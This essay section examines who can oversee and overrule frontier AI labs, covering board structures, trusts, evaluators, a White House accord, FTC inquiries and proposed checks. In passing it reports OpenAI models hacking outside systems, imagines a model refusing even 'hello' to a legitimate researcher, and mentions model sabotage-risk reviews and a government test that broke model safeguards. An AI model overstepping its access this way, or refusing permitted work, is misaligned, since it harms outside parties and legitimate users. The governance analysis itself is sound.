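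## Which governance structures could tell precaution from self-interest?

Outsiders can judge a lab's reasons only if someone independent can see what it does. For that judgement to matter, someone must also be able to overrule the lab. By late 2026, several bodies had some of these powers at the leading labs, but hardly any could both see what a lab was doing and overrule it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic?

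In most public companies, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. People who have bought Anthropic's shares since it went public in November have almost no such power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, two special shares carry most of the power to decide who runs the company but no claim on its profits.

One Anthropic share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gives the trust the power to elect four of the seven directors. Another belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three directors, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,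 explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have been left in their company for 90 days.

Anthropic's biggest outside investors have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Suppliers have some leverage through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but nothing suggests any of them has used it to press the company.

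This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits. The trust is mainly responsible for protecting the public from a mistake by the founders, and it is less well equipped to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a planned model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them so that a new majority could stop the release or dismiss Amodei. That could take weeks, and the company could release the model in a day.

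The trustees get advance notice of certain important decisions, which gives them some time to act. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that they can also block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed by late October.

The trust can also lose its majority on the board if it leaves a seat empty. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October. If the board had split three against three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote as chief executive.

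The trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In October the trustees were the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

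The trustees are distinguished people, but none has made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

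### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, the committee has clearer power over a single release than Anthropic's trustees do.

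But it has to choose to use that power. Normally Altman, or someone acting in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough. Stokel-Walker also reports that many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

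In November 2023, OpenAI's earlier board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Even so, any overseer who wants to dismiss a popular chief executive now has to consider whether the staff will leave too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws on that episode to warn against assuming that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper.

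Google and Meta have no comparable body for AI. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him more than half the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Google's parent company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never announced who sat on it. The two companies negotiated for years over giving DeepMind more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. If Zuckerberg or Google's founders decided to release a dangerous model, only regulators, courts or their own staff could stop them.

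### Evaluators, auditors and investigators

In September, Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. By the end of November, according to Amodei, they had begun work.

Evaluators with the kind of access employees have could uncover a lab's motives, which they can't do by testing a finished model. If a lab stops customers from using its model to design chips and says the reason is safety, an evaluator who can read internal messages might find that the safety team asked for the limit after a worrying test. Or she might find that the sales team asked for it after a competitor's launch, and that the safety team heard about it later.

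METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done more limited reviews of this kind. When METR (2025) assessed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR conceded that its methods wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game the review. For a report on the model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the uncut version and judged what Anthropic had removed from the public one. That is useful because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides instructions for a cyberattack or an embarrassing failure.

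The White House promoted a weaker form of outside checking. On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, and an outside auditor checks whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's own directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

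The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had already noticed the danger but no one had both the power and the will to act, so another report to the company's own directors might not have helped.

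The FTC can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

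The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can treat a broken public promise as deception, so voluntary safety commitments may have some legal force if they are specific enough to show that a company broke them. Its orders can be severe, and in 2023 it got the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to agree not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. But it usually acts after the harm, and it doesn't license AI models. It is also open to political influence, as Trump showed when he removed its two Democratic members in March 2025. An FTC inquiry could uncover misconduct, but it could also become a way to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

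| Check | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of certain decisions | No known duty to publish | Some major decisions, on undisclosed terms; otherwise it must work through directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | The company's safety assessments | The law requires little | The release of a model |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Roughly what employees see | Incidents and findings | Nothing |
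| White House accord | An auditor sees the company's controls | No public reports required | Nothing by law |
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony it demands | Complaints and settlements | Unfair or deceptive practices, usually afterwards |

The evaluators probably see the most but have the least power to stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation can stop a release, but the public would learn little about why it did or didn't. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

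### What would each explanation predict?

A lab may announce a restriction on a model in the same words whether it is acting out of caution or protecting its business. Its motive should show in what it does when caution and profit conflict.

| | If the motive is precaution | If the motive is self-interest | What fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under the limit | The lab's own researchers as well as outsiders | Customers and competitors only | A ban on weapons instructions, which the lab doesn't need itself |
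| What it costs | The lab keeps the limit even if rivals don't follow | The lab drops the limit once it loses sales | A delay too short to lose customers |
| When it starts and ends | When evidence of danger changes | When a rival launches something or the lab needs money | A limit that starts on launch day, when both sales and misuse begin |
| What the lab explains | Its evidence, and the conditions for lifting the limit | As little as possible | Keeping back details that would help attackers |
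| Who grants exceptions | An outside body | The lab | The lab deciding alone because no outside body exists yet |

A lab's behavior helps distinguish precaution from self-interest only if it is much more likely under one motive than the other. Suppose each motive starts at 50 percent probability. A lab then accepts a strict limit on its own research, which 60 percent of cautious labs and 20 percent of self-interested ones would do. The probability of precaution rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. If the lab instead endorses a mild disclosure law, which 90 percent of cautious labs and 80 percent of self-interested ones would do, the probability rises only to 53 percent. These percentages are invented, but many arguments about the labs rely on weak evidence like the endorsement.

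Anthropic's prospectus is evidence that fits both explanations. Lansing quotes its warning to investors that the rules the company supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this may deserve more trust than a press release. But lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and a company loses nothing by mentioning one. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. A cautious lab or a selfish one might take that position, though a month later Anthropic briefly delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals.

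The table has a more serious limitation. As in the licence claim, a lab that sincerely fears catastrophe may refuse to let outsiders decide anything because it doesn't trust them with something so dangerous. It would then look self-interested in the last row, even if nobody at the lab cared about money. Whether a lab hands decisions over is therefore weak evidence about its sincerity, but it is good evidence about whether fear has made the lab unwilling to accept checks, which may matter more to the public.

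### Designs that would test a lab's reasons

A good rule would make cautious and self-interested labs behave in visibly different ways. One way is to let an outside body decide who gets access to a restricted model. Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos, so nobody can tell whether a neutral judge would have chosen the same ones. If an independent panel reviewed the same applications and approved many competent security teams that the lab had refused, particularly competitors of the lab's partners, that would expose favouritism. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for social media by having a national regulator, not the platform, decide which researchers qualify for access to internal data.

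A panel would be slower than the lab and would know less about the model. It might approve someone dangerous, so the lab should be able to suspend a user at once and have the panel review the decision afterwards. Large security firms could also capture the panel, because they can spare staff to serve on it and would gain from keeping the best tools away from smaller rivals. Publishing approval rates for small and large applicants would make capture easier to spot.

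Equal limits on internal and external use would address the complaint about Fable 5 that Anthropic restricted other people's AI research while continuing its own. A lab that considers a model too dangerous for outsiders would have to put its own staff through the same approval process. The rule can't ban all internal use, because a lab has to study a dangerous model to make it safer, but it could allow safety tests while delaying research on making AI more capable.

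Labs would then be tempted to label too much of their work as safety research. Teaching a model to find its own mistakes, for instance, makes it both safer and a better product. Embedded evaluators could compare the labels with the computing records. If the share of a lab's computing labeled as safety work rose from 5 percent before the rule to 40 percent a month later, the evaluators would have good reason to ask what had changed.

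Expiry dates would expose restrictions that outlast the danger. Suppose a limit lapsed after six months unless the lab published fresh evidence for it. The lab would struggle to do so if a competitor had already sold the same ability for months without harm. But some dangers don't fade. Instructions for making a pathogen will be just as harmful in six months, and safety staff would have to spend time defending limits that clearly should stay. Renewal can also become a formality. Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An outsider should therefore approve each renewal.

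Excluded researchers also need a way to appeal. A disease modeller who finds that an AI model won't respond even to "hello" should be able to get a decision from an outside panel within, say, ten working days. If the panel overturned most refusals to people who build AI models but few refusals to biologists, the lab's filter on AI development would start to look like protection from competition.

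Meta has tried something like this for posts on its platforms. It funds the Oversight Board through a trust, and in the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) it commits to following the board's decisions on individual pieces of content. But the board's advice on general policy doesn't bind Meta. An AI panel with the same powers could restore one biologist's access while the filter kept refusing everyone else. Appeals would also give attackers a chance to learn how the filters work, so the panel would have to check identities and keep some of its reasons secret. A lab that paid for the panel could underfund it, which is a reason to fund it from a compulsory charge on all frontier labs.

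A competition agency could review safety rules before they take effect, estimating what each rule would cost firms of different sizes and whether it would help the leaders stay ahead. The agency would check its estimates two years later. This would expose rules that force small developers to close without making anyone much safer. Some safety advocates already want antitrust enforcement alongside safety rules. In its advice to the White House on AI policy, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for both mandatory off-switches and "robust antitrust enforcement", which suggests that not everyone who fears AI wants a few protected companies.

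A review takes time, and competition officials aren't experts on pathogens or runaway software. They should give their opinion by a deadline, and the legislature should make the final decision. Companies that dislike every safety rule would try to use the review to obstruct new ones, and an agency run by political appointees might help them.

The last design is publicly funded computing, which would let universities check the labs' claims without their permission. If academics could show that a two-year-old open-weight model already does what a lab calls too dangerous to release, the lab would need a better reason for withholding its own model. Renting 1,000 advanced chips at about $2 an hour each costs roughly $17.5 million a year. That would pay for a lot of testing but not for training a model near the frontier, so academics would still need access to the labs' models. California has begun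 planning a public cluster, CalCompute, under SB 53. Much of the money for such projects could go to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which own large parts of Anthropic. Publicly owned machines would reduce that problem, though a government would still buy most of the chips from a few suppliers.

### Who is qualified to check?

All of these bodies would need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work at the labs. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that requirement and the threat of fines, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

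Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that and works at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one who earns the same, with money from the lab's own backers, isn't independent. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it may be able to pay well. That doesn't fully answer Karpf's objection, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement if it disliked the evaluators' findings.

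Companies don't know everything that matters, so the usual reply that governments lack the expertise to do better is only partly right. Anthropic did know more about Mythos than any official when it decided to withhold the model. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards breaking Fable 5's safeguards in a short test, so a government can evidently hire capable people when it tries.

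Money is a large part of the problem. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $84 million every eleven hours. If the center spent the whole $84 million on salaries of $400,000, it could employ 210 people but would have nothing left for computers.

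Karpf is right that an industry shouldn't choose its own police, but private evaluators could still do the technical work if, as ARI proposes, the government approved them and kept the power to act. The evaluators should also report directly to the government. The labs could pay for the evaluations through a compulsory fee that they couldn't withdraw after a bad report. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already funds its examiners largely through fees on those banks.

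Even a regulator with legal authority and full access may act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it still had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the problems and had the power to force changes, but they moved too slowly. An AI regulator would need deadlines for acting on its evaluators' findings, because a model can cause harm much faster than a bank can fail.
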